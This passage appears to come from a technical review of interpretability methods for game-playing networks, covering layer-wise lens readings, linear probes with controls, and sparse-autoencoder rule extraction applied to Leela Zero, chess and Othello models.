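| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (complete network) | 2268 |

Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, barely changes until about layer 10, and then rises steeply. The last four layers account for 62% of the total gain. By the usual Elo formula, the complete network would score about 97% against the same network without its final layer.

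The ranking of the moves also settles late. On 10,000 positions, the correlation between each layer's ranking and the final one stayed near zero through the middle layers and rose sharply only at the end. The policies were about as spread out in early layers as in late ones, so the later layers mostly reorder the moves rather than just putting more probability on a move that was already ranked first. In a minority of positions, though, the policy was close to its final form from early on.

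This looks different from Du's finding that the top moves in Go stand out a quarter of the way through the network, but we can't tell from the two studies whether the networks really differ. Sandmann and colleagues point out that the earlier work on Leela Zero used only measures of divergence. Nobody in either study played Leela Zero's block-10 policy against its block-39 policy, which would be the obvious comparison.

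The chess policies often resemble simple advice. In one puzzle with a forced checkmate in two moves, the policy favoured queen moves when read from the input alone, captures in the early layers, checks by layer 9, and a quiet rook move at layer 12. All of these choices lose, and only the complete network chose the right move, a knight sacrifice. "Capture something" and "give check" are rules a person could use, and someone who stopped at layer 9 might report one of them as what the network had learned.

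The network can also rank the right move first at an intermediate layer and then drop it at a later one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles where this happens. In 63.4% of them, the right move still ranked first just before the final step of the last layer, so the change often happens in that single step. The right moves were mostly sacrifices, checks and captures, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves. In 97.0% of the puzzles, however, the value head gave the position after the right move a better chance of winning than the position after the move the policy chose.

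The researchers measured how much each layer's policy favoured moves that improve a given feature of the position, such as the safety of one's own king. For every legal move, they multiplied the change in the feature by the move's probability, then summed the results. Late layers favoured safety more than early ones did. When the researchers shifted the output of layer 13 so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. It also failed some puzzles it had previously solved, though far fewer than it gained on a general set.

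The same sum would work for shape in Go, with the number of empty triangles a move creates as the feature. If the total fell at some block relative to the total for matched local moves, that block would be a good place to look for the penalty for empty triangles. However, the chess results suggest that a rule found in block 20, for example, would describe only that block, since later blocks can override it.

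### When the lens shows nothing

A blank reading from the lens is weak evidence that the information is missing. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) compares two versions of the lens on a language model that reasons about chess in words. In layer 28, the plain lens identified the piece the model was about to name roughly 0% of the time. The other version, which first converts the layer's numbers into the form the final layer uses, was right about 94% of the time. That model is a very different kind of network from Leela Zero, whose channels seem to keep their meaning better. But the lens could miss information in the same way in a Go channel that has changed roles, or that sits one row off like channel 24.

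Some versions of the lens learn the conversion by training to match the network's final output. Sandmann and colleagues note that this penalises the disagreements they were looking for. A learned conversion could make block 10 appear to agree with block 39 when it doesn't. To find when a judgement first appears, it seems sensible to start with the plain lens, trust it when it finds something, and use a learned lens to check where it finds nothing.

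### From the heads back to the tower

With the heads' weights, someone looking for rules can ask why the value of one channel, 166, is higher at F4 than at D4, rather than why Leela Zero gives F4 the higher logit. In the invented example, the answer would explain half of the difference in logits.

"The network prefers moves where channel 166 is high" would not yet be a rule, because it is nearly circular. The policy head contains almost nothing that a player could check at the board. For each move, it takes one number from each channel's grid, and the patterns of stones that produced those numbers are no longer separate.

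The next place to look is the last block. Its second convolution computes what to add to channel 166 at each point from a 3 by 3 square across 256 channels, using 2,304 weights where the head used one. Because neighbouring points also contribute, a condition about the arrangement of stones could in principle show up here. However, the block's input already contains an earlier version of channel 166, so the difference between F4 and D4 may have arisen in an earlier block. Recording that difference after each of the forty blocks would show which blocks increased it most, and those are the ones to examine.

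The network may compute the answer many layers before the policy and value heads. Du traced how the network evaluates ladders and found that most of the effect went through channel 118 in the first five blocks.

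## Testing the late layers for concepts that players already use

Du found channel 118 by tracing back a change in the network's output. Probing instead starts with a concept that players already have a word for, such as an eye or an empty triangle, and tests whether the network's internal numbers encode it. A researcher trains a small model, called a probe, to predict the concept from those numbers, while the network stays fixed.

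### How a probe works

The concept first needs a definition. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) treats a concept as any function of the network's input that a person can write down. One example outputs 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. In Go, the function could output 1 if a move at a given point would make an empty triangle. The researcher runs it on thousands of positions to get the labels, gives the same positions to the network, and records the activations after one block. The probe then computes

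P(concept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each of them, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b on most of the positions, and the researcher measures the probe's accuracy on the rest. Repeating this for all forty blocks of Leela Zero would show where the concept is easiest to read.

For a concept about a single move, h can be the 256 channel values at that move's point. All 92,416 numbers would suit a question about the whole board, such as whether it contains an empty triangle, but the answer to that is probably yes in most middle-game positions.

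This kind of probe is linear, meaning that it only adds up weighted activations. A more powerful probe might itself compute the concept from the stones, so its success would show little about the network. However, a linear probe can miss concepts that the network stores in a nonlinear form. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), which also uses linear probes, acknowledges that a network is not guaranteed to store its knowledge linearly.

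### Why a probe needs controls

The simplest control is a probe trained on the raw board. If it does as well as the probe on block 35, the network's computation has not improved the probe's accuracy.

A linear probe on the raw board can't identify empty triangles correctly in every position. Suppose Black is about to play D4 and the only nearby stones are two black ones. The move makes an empty triangle if they are on D5 and E4, or on C4 and D3. It makes a straight line if they are on D5 and D3, or on C4 and E4. A linear probe gives each stone a fixed weight. Each pair of positions uses the same four stones once, so the two triangles have the same total score as the two lines. The probe therefore can't put both triangles above a threshold and both lines below it. If a linear probe on a later block separates all four positions, it must be using a combination of stones that the network computed.

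But the network may not have learned that combination. A network with random weights also mixes neighbouring stones and applies ReLUs, and some of its 256 channels may happen to separate triangles from lines. A second control is therefore to train the probe on an untrained network of the same design. Only the trained network's margin over that result reflects training.

Training a probe on shuffled labels can help catch mistakes in the experiment. A probe with 92,416 weights can fit almost any labels on a few thousand positions, so researchers have to test it on positions it hasn't seen. Even this test can mislead if the training and test sets include positions from the same game, because two positions one move apart are nearly identical. To check, a researcher can give each game the labels of a different game and retrain the probe. Any result better than guessing then comes from this overlap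 or from a simple cue such as the move number.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used another control for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They scrambled the boards by moving every cell to a fixed random place, and trained a second probe on the network's activations for these boards. A scrambled board contains the same information as the original but none of the shapes that matter in Hex. The probes easily detected two concepts related to ladders, which also occur in Hex, but did barely better on real boards than on scrambled ones, so accuracy alone would have made these concepts look well learned. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the difference was small because these concepts occur along the edges, where few arrangements are possible.

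### Ten thousand annotated games

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) applied probing to Go in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*. They collected about 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed lower-rated players' games until 2016. The 9,524 games on full-size boards have 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

The researchers labelled positions in two ways. For cuts, eyes, ladders and walls, they wrote programs that check the board. A wall, for example, is a row of at least four adjacent stones of one colour. For vaguer concepts they used the comments, so a position counted as an example of "shape" if the comment on it contained that word. They used comments this way for the 30 most common Go terms and, as controls, for 60 ordinary words such as "the" and "trying".

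They probed two networks. One learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and reached 1 kyu, a solid amateur level, on the Online Go Server. The other, ELF OpenGo, was trained by reinforcement learning, much like AlphaGo Zero. The imitation network receives each group's number of liberties as input, while ELF OpenGo receives only the stones and part of the game's history.

Tomlin and colleagues trained a separate probe for every term on every layer, counting the raw board as layer 0. They measured each probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random position whose comment contains the term higher than a random position whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. The table shows some of the terms, with the AUC at the best layer.

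| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | Repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Influence | Long-range effect of stones | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Overplay | Overly aggressive move | 0.64 | 0.70 |
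| Sente | Initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Shape | Quality of a group of stones | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The Go terms averaged 0.68 in the imitation network and 0.70 in ELF OpenGo, and were significantly more predictable than the control words. They were also significantly more predictable from the imitation network than from an untrained copy of it, but Tomlin and colleagues don't report this comparison for ELF OpenGo. The terms ranked in almost the same order in both networks, with a correlation of 0.97. Since the networks differ in training, design and input, the scores probably depend at least as much on the words and how reviewers use them as on what either network learned.

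One control word, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than "ko" in both networks. Tomlin and colleagues attribute this to a correlation with some of the Go concepts. A high score shows that something in the position predicts the word, but it may not be what the word means. For example, "fuseki", the Japanese term for the opening, scored 0.85 and 0.84, but a probe might achieve this largely by counting stones.

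Scores were much higher for the four patterns that programs could check, averaging 0.96 and 0.98. Ladders had by far the lowest scores of the four, and the imitation network often misplayed them. The program for ladders marks any point where a group in atari can run and end up with exactly two liberties. In the earlier example, that includes White's move at E4 whether or not there is a ladder breaker on Q16, so even a perfect score would not show that a network can tell a working ladder from a broken one. Wu tested this more directly by training a network to predict ladders.

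### What commentators leave out

Reviewers often don't mention an eye or an atari because everybody can see it, and they also mention things that never happened in the game. The word "shape" is a further problem because reviewers use it for praise as well as criticism. One comment in the data begins "Bad shape" and then recommends a different move.

Comments that mention bad shape where there is none lower the score much more than missing comments do. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 out of 1,000 positions contain bad shape, that reviewers mention it in only 20 of them, and that a probe detects it perfectly. The probe also gives high scores to the 80 positions where reviewers didn't mention it. These count as mistakes, but the AUC is still 0.96. If 20 more comments use the word "shape" about positions without bad shape, the AUC falls to 0.71, although the probe hasn't changed. It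 would fall to 0.64, ELF OpenGo's actual score, if only a little over a third of the mentions were about bad shape on the board.

The low score for shape therefore doesn't show whether the network represents bad shape very well or hardly at all. A researcher could find out by labeling the positions with a program that detects empty triangles. Tomlin and colleagues did not include empty triangles among their four patterns.

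Missing comments distort what the probe learns more than they lower its score. Reviewers mention bad shape when it seems worth raising, probably because it mattered in the game or the player seemed likely to repeat it. A probe trained on their comments therefore learns to predict when a teacher would mention bad shape. This could be an advantage, since a teacher's judgement of when an empty triangle matters reflects some exceptions to the rule against it, but the labels don't show which positions the teacher considered and passed over.

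### At what depth the concepts appear

The patterns that programs could check were easiest to decode in the early layers of both networks, while the terms from comments were easiest to decode in the middle to late layers. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that comments describe high-level abstractions, which the networks form late. Another possible reason is that reviewers tend to write about the move they would have played, and the late layers contain the network's choice of move. In ELF OpenGo, the comment terms became harder to decode in the final layers.

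Other games show different trends. Lovering and colleagues found that in Hex, concepts that could win the game immediately were easiest to decode in the final layers, while those that mattered only in the long term were easiest to decode in the middle layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed an 18-layer chess transformer for six concepts, such as control of the centre. Accuracy was around 80–85% in the early layers for well-defined concepts, and typically 50–65% by layer 15. They call the late layers "alien". A more mundane explanation is that a network near its output no longer needs to keep the reasons for a move separate from the move's score.

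The same could happen in Leela Zero if it merges the penalty for bad shape into channel 166. A probe might then work well in block 20 but poorly in block 39, so probing only the final blocks could miss a concept that affects the choice of move.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. For knight outposts (well-supported squares for a knight), one type of probe's score fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. They take this as evidence that the network memorised typical positions. But the network plays Chess960 much worse than standard chess, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the probe, which was trained only on standard positions.

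### A territory channel nobody asked for

Researchers can also look at a network's channels without training a probe. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu describes pictures he had made several years earlier of the activations in a small Go network. The network was trained only to predict a human player's next move, and its training did not include the winner or the score, but one channel still looked to a Go player like a map of who would own each part of the board.

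The channel was one of 16 that the network summarised over the whole board by global pooling, just before scoring the moves. Wu could interpret most of the 16. Some marked the areas that each player controlled, and he thought the network used these to choose between risky and safe moves. Another activated at any ko worth fighting over. Five others responded to the last two moves in distinct ways that he found hard to understand.

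Wu thinks this helps explain why AlphaGo Zero gained so much from using one network for both moves and value. A network that predicts moves already develops something close to what it needs to estimate the winner. This is also encouraging for rule extraction, since a network can form a concept players would recognise without being given labels for it. However, Wu identified the channels by eye and did not measure how well they matched territory or test whether an untrained network would produce similar pictures.

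### Present or used

The main objection to probing is that a probe shows only that information is present in the network, and later blocks may not use it. A rule about the network has to describe what affects its moves. Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, note that several studies have questioned the reliability of probing. Probes for future moves have the same limitation, since decoding a later move doesn't show that it influenced the network's choice of the present one.

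Watching the network play helps a little. Lovering and colleagues built positions in Hex that a player could win only by using a given concept correctly, and by the end of training their agent could win them for every concept that helps to connect stones. It did worse with dead cells, which are empty cells that can't affect the result whoever fills them, and still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests. This may be partly because the agent encoded the concept less well, since the probes also did worse on it. Lovering and colleagues also point out that a wasted move does no harm if it leaves the result unchanged. The same is true of an empty triangle when a Go network is far ahead.

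Interventions, such as Singh and colleagues' zeroing of neurons, test directly whether a network uses a concept. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses an experiment by Li and colleagues on an Othello network that receives only a list of moves. Probes could recover the board from the network's activations. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to moves legal on that board, so the network was using the information the probes had found.

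For bad shape in Go, a researcher could take the position with black stones on D5 and E4 and replace the activations at D4 with

h′ = h − ((w·h + b) / |w|²) w

which is the smallest change that brings the probe's output down to 50%. If D4's logit then rises relative to F4's, and changes of the same size in random directions have no such effect, the network was probably using the information to score the move. But activations in Leela Zero are never negative after a block, and the subtraction could make some of them negative. Activation patching, which Du used to study ladders, avoids this problem by copying activations from another real position.

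If the logit stays the same, the network might still use another copy of the information, perhaps at a neighbouring point. If the logit rises, the network might be responding to the low number of liberties rather than the triangle, since the probe's weights could reflect both.

### A detector for bad shape

A probe that passed all these tests would compute a weighted sum of 256 channels that is high wherever a move makes bad shape, but no player could calculate that sum at the board. If a program labelled the training positions, the researcher had already written down the condition for bad shape, and the probe shows only that the network has matching information. If the labels came from comments, nobody has written down the condition, and someone would have to study the positions where the sum is high to find out what they have in common.

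The detector does not list the exceptions in either case. Its output could be equally high for a wasteful triangle in a quiet position and for one that saves a group by adding a liberty. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, found a similar problem in LoGos, a language model that recommends Go moves and explains them in words. They trained it further on the comments that Tomlin and colleagues had collected, with added labels for terms such as atari. They tested it on 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the place of one stone, which makes a given move an atari in one position but not in the other. The model labelled the move correctly in both positions for only 14.6% of the pairs, and labelled it an atari in both for 58.1%.

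In the positions where the move was not an atari, a different move was far better. When the model wrongly labelled the bad move an atari and clearly preferred one of the two, it preferred the bad move 90.8% of the time, compared with 50.0% when it labelled the move correctly. It had a clear preference in at most about a tenth of these cases, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the label caused the preference. But the result is what one would expect from a player who has learned that atari is good but not when to ignore it.

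Pairs of this kind would also be a demanding test for a shape probe. With black stones on D5 and E4, adding a white stone on E5 means a black move at D4 no longer makes an empty triangle, so the detector's output should drop sharply. Finding the exceptions requires a different search, starting with positions where the detector's output is high and the network plays the move anyway.

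## Turning internal features into if-then rules

Probing requires a researcher to define a concept first, but another approach starts from the network's own activity. The researcher splits the activity into parts, collects positions where one part is active, and looks for a short description of what those positions have in common. This description becomes the rule's "if" condition. To find the "then" effect, the researcher changes that part of the activity and observes what happens. The closest demonstrations are on Othello networks, which are much smaller than Leela Zero.

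### Sparse autoencoders

Single channels are often a poor starting point for rules because one channel may respond to several unrelated things. This can happen when a network represents more concepts than it has channels by spreading each concept over several of them. To separate these concepts, researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

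In Leela Zero, the list x could be the 256 channel values at one point of the board after one block. The standard autoencoder, as Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, computes

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

where f(x) holds the activation of every feature and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The matrices W_e and W_d and the constants b_e and b_d come from training, which minimises the average of

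‖x − x̂‖₂ + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the size of the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the feature activations. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Each column of W_d is a feature's direction in the 256-channel space and has a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling the columns.

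The penalty depends on the total activation, not on how many features are active. Four features with activation 1 get the same penalty as one feature with activation 4, although the single feature is the simpler description. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested a version that raises each activation to a power p, which falls from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 0.2, the penalty is 4 for the four features and about 1.3 for the single one.

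In a UCLA master's thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), Zhang penalises the number of active features directly and drops the reconstruction error. The autoencoder's output replaces the original activations, and training rewards it for keeping the network's move predictions accurate. This preserves the information that matters for the moves, but the autoencoder could reach the right predictions through a different computation from the network's own. A compromise is to keep the reconstruction error and add a term for predicting the move scores from the features. Tan, Zhao and colleagues do this in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a network that learns to sort objects by hidden rules.

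### From a feature to a tree

Suppose an autoencoder trained on a late block of Leela Zero has a feature 1207, which is active at some empty points and not at others. (The feature and all its numbers are invented.) The researcher collects points where it is active and an equal number where it is not. She then describes each point with predicates, which are yes/no facts that a program can check, such as whether the player to move has a stone directly above the point.

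A program then fits a decision tree, a series of yes/no tests in which each answer leads either to another test or to a prediction. At each stage, the program picks the predicate that best separates the active points from the inactive ones. A tree for feature 1207 might have five branches, with these results on 2,000 points from games the program had not used:

| Branch | Feature active | Feature inactive | Prediction |
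|---|---|---|---|
| No own stone above the point | 20 | 610 | Inactive |
| Own stone above, none to the right | 30 | 240 | Inactive |
| Own stones above and to the right, diagonal point between them occupied | 15 | 70 | Inactive |
| The same with the diagonal point empty, and an adjacent own group in atari | 35 | 40 | Inactive |
| The same with the diagonal point empty, and no adjacent own group in atari | 900 | 40 | Active |

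The tests along the last branch give the rule:

If the player has a stone above and a stone to the right, the diagonal point is empty, and none of the player's adjacent groups is in atari, then feature 1207 is active.

The point D4 satisfies all four conditions when there are black stones on D5 and E4 and nothing on E5. The first three conditions describe an empty triangle, a concept the researcher never supplied, and the fourth makes an exception for moves that might rescue a group. If several branches of a tree predict activity, the full rule joins their conditions with OR.

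The rule is right in 900 of the 940 cases where it predicts activity, so its precision is 96%. It finds 900 of the 1,000 active points, so its recall is 90%. The F1 score, the usual summary of the two, is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R, which is 0.93 here.

That score depends heavily on the equal numbers of active and inactive points. If the feature is active at 1% of empty points in ordinary games, 100,000 such points include 1,000 active and 99,000 inactive ones. The rule still finds 900 of the active points, but it picks out 4% of the inactive ones too, or 3,960. Its precision falls to 19% and its F1 score to 0.31. Equal samples are fine for fitting a tree, but the final score should come from every point in a set of games not used for fitting.

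### From the feature to the move

So far the rule only predicts a feature, which a player can't use. If the autoencoder describes the channels after the last block, the feature's effect on the moves can be calculated from the policy head's weights. Let d be the feature's direction and f its activation at a point p. The feature adds roughly f(u·d) to the logit of a move at p and f(v·d) to the logit of the move one row above, where u and v are the weights of the aligned and shifted grids. If u·d is −0.4 and the activation is 3, the logit at p falls by 1.2, and the move's probability relative to the other moves falls to about 30% of what it would be without the feature.

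For earlier blocks, the researcher has to test the rule by experiment. The simplest experiment is to replace x with x − f·d at that point and run the later blocks on the result. This removes one feature but keeps all the others, along with whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If the rule is right, the logit for D4 should rise relative to F4, and removing an unrelated feature of similar size should not have the same effect.

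### Rules from Othello networks

Zhang carried out most of these steps on a six-layer transformer for 6 by 6 Othello. The network trained on about 5.7 million games of random legal moves, so it learned the rules but no strategy. In a position with k legal moves, on average 99.62% of its top k predictions are legal.

Zhang trained an autoencoder on each layer's output and a transcoder that uses the inputs to the layer's main calculation to predict what that calculation will add. In Leela Zero, the transcoder would stand in for a block's two convolutions. Each model had room for 8,192 features, though many never became active. Zhang described the positions with about 700 predicates, such as which squares are occupied, which discs the last move flipped and how many moves are legal, and fitted decision trees up to ten tests deep. The table shows how many features had a tree with an F1 score above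 0.99.

| Layer | Transcoder | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 35.8% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 28.2% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| 5 (last) | 1.8% | 6.8% |

Rules seem harder to extract from the final layers than from the early ones, where many rules are very short. One feature in layer 0 is active until someone plays on either of two particular squares. A feature in layer 1 is active when the board holds at least 28 discs and fewer than three moves are legal. In layer 4, by contrast, 74% of the features that decision trees could describe well needed between five and ten tests in a row. The last layer also uses many more features at once, an average of 228 in the transcoder compared with 30 in the layer before.

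Zhang reports that, with a looser threshold of 0.9, a single tree explains just over 70% of the features in both models. This figure may be too high, since the thesis's counts for each layer add up to 67% for the transcoders and 50% for the autoencoders. Zhang also fitted random forests, which combine the votes of 100 trees, to test whether the remaining features needed a more complicated rule or different predicates. For 13% of transcoder features and 20% of autoencoder features, neither a tree nor a forest reached 0.9. Zhang concludes that the list of predicates is a bigger obstacle than the simplicity of trees.

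Singh and colleagues found a different pattern in OthelloGPT, an eight-layer network for the full 8 by 8 board. They fitted trees to its neurons without an autoencoder, and the most rule-like neurons were in layers 5 and 6. They left out layer 7, the last one, because it seems to clean up the output in a way that simple rules don't explain well. The two studies may therefore agree about the end of the network. Zhang argues that autoencoders produce cleaner rules than raw neurons do, but the studies' scores aren't comparable. Singh and colleagues measured how well a tree predicts the strength of a neuron's activity, while Zhang's F1 score only concerns whether a feature is active.

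Singh and colleagues also tested their trees by replacing the well-described neurons in whole layers with the trees' outputs. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas its performance dropped sharply when they removed the same neurons instead. Replacement is a demanding test for a set of rules because errors that look small in each neuron could add up to a bad move.

Zhang's interventions were narrower, with all six made in a single game on features that Zhang had selected. In the most striking one, Zhang swapped the activations of the layer-0 features for "the last move was 32" and "the last move was 18". The probability on squares that were legal only after move 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability on the square that was legal only after move 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. In another, Zhang removed nine layer-4 features related to an opponent's disc on square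 8. The probability of a move that should have become legal without the disc rose from 0.02% to 7.4%, but that of two moves that should have become illegal fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%. Removing the corresponding features in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. The features affect the moves, but the rules predicted the direction of the change better than its size.

### A bag of heuristics

Singh and colleagues built on a 2024 project that had found rules in individual neurons of OthelloGPT. The project's researchers thought the network had probably learned a "bag of heuristics", or many separate rules of thumb, rather than one general procedure for updating the board. For example, one neuron is active when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards one player's colour. This shift is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct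 it.

The rule about A4 doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. Other neurons handle those cases, which makes the complete list of rules very long. Because Leela Zero uses convolutions, it would need far fewer copies of each rule, mainly one for each rotation and reflection.

The 2024 project also found hundreds of neurons that detect the disc patterns making a particular move legal. Zeroing these neurons in the middle and later layers slightly reduced the move's probability, but zeroing them in the last layer increased it by an average of 15%. This is probably because the network was trained on random games, in which every legal move is equally likely, so the last layer lowers the probability of moves that earlier layers raised too much. Someone who had read only the neurons' conditions would have predicted the wrong direction for the effect in the last layer.

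### What an autoencoder can miss

An autoencoder can produce many readable features and still miss the ones a person would expect. In an early test in 2024, linear probes could identify 180 facts about individual squares from the activations of an Othello network, such as whether a square was empty or held an opponent's disc. An autoencoder with 1,024 features had a good match for only nine of them, all about whether a square was empty. Changing the autoencoder's design and using earlier layers raised the number of matches to 33. The network was also undertrained, since about 5% of the moves it predicted were illegal, so nine probably underestimates the method.

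The autoencoder may have learned combinations of squares instead. One of its features was active when F2 to F6 all held white discs, which is easy to understand but isn't a fact about a single square. How much this matters depends on how one scores the autoencoder, and Karvonen and colleagues propose two scores. For coverage, they take every fact on a list, find the feature that predicts it best, and average the F1 scores:

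Coverage = (1/|G|) Σ max F1(feature i, fact g)

where the sum runs over the facts g in the list G, and the maximum over the features i. For board reconstruction, they keep every feature that is at least 95% precise for some fact, and predict the fact whenever any of those features is active.

Suppose F3 is white in many positions, and the feature for F2 to F6 is active in 5% of them. The feature has perfect precision for a white disc on F3 but a recall of 5%, so its F1 score is under 0.1 and it adds almost nothing to coverage. It still counts fully towards board reconstruction, where other features can identify the white disc in the remaining positions. A similar feature in Go might be active only for empty triangles next to a weak group. It would be a poor detector of empty triangles in general but might be a better guide to when they matter.

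Later work shows how much the autoencoder's design matters. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared eight designs on OthelloGPT, each with between 184 and 260 active features per position. Their board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. So if one autoencoder had no feature for bad shape, that would be weak evidence that the network doesn't represent bad shape. Even the best designs don't give a short explanation of a position, because around 200 features are active at once.

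Combining features that are each fairly precise can also give an imprecise rule. Tan and colleagues looked for features that show which of four buckets their network was about to put an object in, and kept only those with a precision of at least 80%. Together these covered every case, but predicting a bucket whenever any of its features was active was right only 51% of the time. The features had many correct cases in common but made different mistakes. The branches of a decision tree can't overlap in this way, but features or trees joined with OR can.

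### Choosing predicates for Go

This approach doesn't require a concept for the feature at the start, but someone still has to write the predicates, and the tree can use only the facts they express. Zhang deliberately left out strategic predicates because the Othello network had learned from random play. Rules for a network trained to win at Go would need them. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) found features for stability (whether the opponent can still flip a disc) even in OthelloGPT, which also learned from random moves.

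The simplest list of predicates for Go would give the contents of the points around a move. A 5 by 5 square has 24 points besides the centre, and each can be empty, off the board, or occupied by either player, which makes 96 predicates. These are enough to identify an empty triangle but not to count liberties, because a group can extend far outside the square, and working out its liberties one point at a time would take an impractically deep tree. The list should therefore also include facts about groups, such as whether a group has one, two or more liberties, along with the distance to the edge and the location of the last move.

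Counting predicates also help by shortening rules. A predicate that counts the diagonal points an opponent controls reduces the rule of thumb for false eyes from six clauses to one test.

Adding more powerful predicates can hide the reasoning that the rule was supposed to reveal. "The ladder works" would make some trees very short, but a player would still have to read the ladder. Predicates that usually occur together cause a different problem. If the list includes both "makes an empty triangle" and "adds at most one liberty", the program will select whichever separates the examples slightly better, and a new sample of games might reverse the choice.

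Strong players can help write the list, but they don't always know their own reasons. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) retells a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the chess program Shredder. He asked a strong player what was wrong with a bad positional move by the program, hoping to turn the answer into a fix. The player replied, "Nah, you just don't play like that." When a feature reflects something players can't explain, the most useful output might be the positions where no tree predicts its activity well. Strong players could look through them and suggest what the list is missing.

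### AlphaGo's list of patterns

The first AlphaGo contained a readable list of patterns alongside its neural networks. Its search used this list, called the rollout policy, to play games out to the end quickly. Most entries were small arrangements of stones, either in the 3 by 3 square around a move or in a diamond of 12 points near the previous move. A few described other features, such as whether a move saved stones from atari. Each entry had a weight, and a move's score was the sum of the weights of the entries it matched, as in Coulom's model.

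According to AlphaGo's 2016 paper in *Nature*, the list predicted 24.2% of moves in human games, compared with 57.0% for the full policy network. It was also about 1,500 times faster, taking 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds. Each entry is easy to read, but with over 100,000 entries, the list was too long for a person to learn.

The difference in accuracy overstates how much accuracy a readable list has to lose, because AlphaGo's designers chose the patterns for speed. Coulom's model, which also considered features such as ladders, had reached 34.9% years earlier, although on different games. The network is still about 22 percentage points more accurate than that. Part of the difference presumably comes from information about distant stones and the state of large groups, which small patterns leave out. Part may come from interactions between entries, since both lists only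 add up each entry's contribution.

A pattern list fitted directly to Leela Zero's move scores, without using any activations, is a useful baseline for rules extracted from inside the network. A researcher could compare it with an equally long list of rules from the autoencoder and trees. If those rules predict the scores no better, analyzing the activations has not improved fidelity, though it may still help explain how the network computes the scores.

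### What a Go study would involve

The autoencoder studies described here used networks for Othello, chess and a simple sorting game, not Go, and it is unclear how well the method carries over to a convolutional network with forty blocks. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, DuPlessie notes that there has been little research on autoencoders outside language models. DuPlessie tried them on a small network trained by reinforcement learning and found some readable features, but also many that never became active.

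Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Cao and colleagues trained each of their own autoencoders on 300 million lists of activations, which took 8 to 16 hours. Leela Zero produces 361 such lists per position, one for each point on the board, so about 830,000 positions, or roughly 4,000 games of 200 moves, would supply as many. More games would be better, since activations are similar at neighbouring points and in successive positions.

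The check with rotated boards also works for features. If feature 1207 detects empty triangles that open to the upper right, there should be three more features for the other diagonal directions, and their trees should be rotated copies of feature 1207's tree, with the same exceptions.

The Othello results suggest starting in the middle of Leela Zero rather than at the end. A feature from block 20 is more likely to have a short rule, and removing it would show whether it affects the policy head's move scores twenty-odd blocks later. If it does, the rule could describe a change in those scores even if nobody can write a readable rule for the last block.

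## Extracting rules about good and bad shape

A decision tree can describe a feature for bad shape only if someone has supplied suitable predicates. Another method uses stones instead of predicates. The researcher removes some stones from a position, records how the network's estimate of the winner changes, and calculates which combinations of stones affect that estimate. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* applies this method to KataGo's value network and reports professional players' judgments of the resulting shapes. It is probably the most direct attempt so far to extract shape rules from a Go network, although it uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

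### The interaction of a set of stones

The method starts from the network's estimate p of White's chance of winning and converts it to log odds, which the paper uses as White's advantage score:

v = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even game scores 0, and a 65% chance for White scores about 0.6. Log odds avoid the distortion from the tanh in Leela Zero's value head. (For Leela Zero, v would be twice the total before the tanh, with the sign reversed when Black is to move.)

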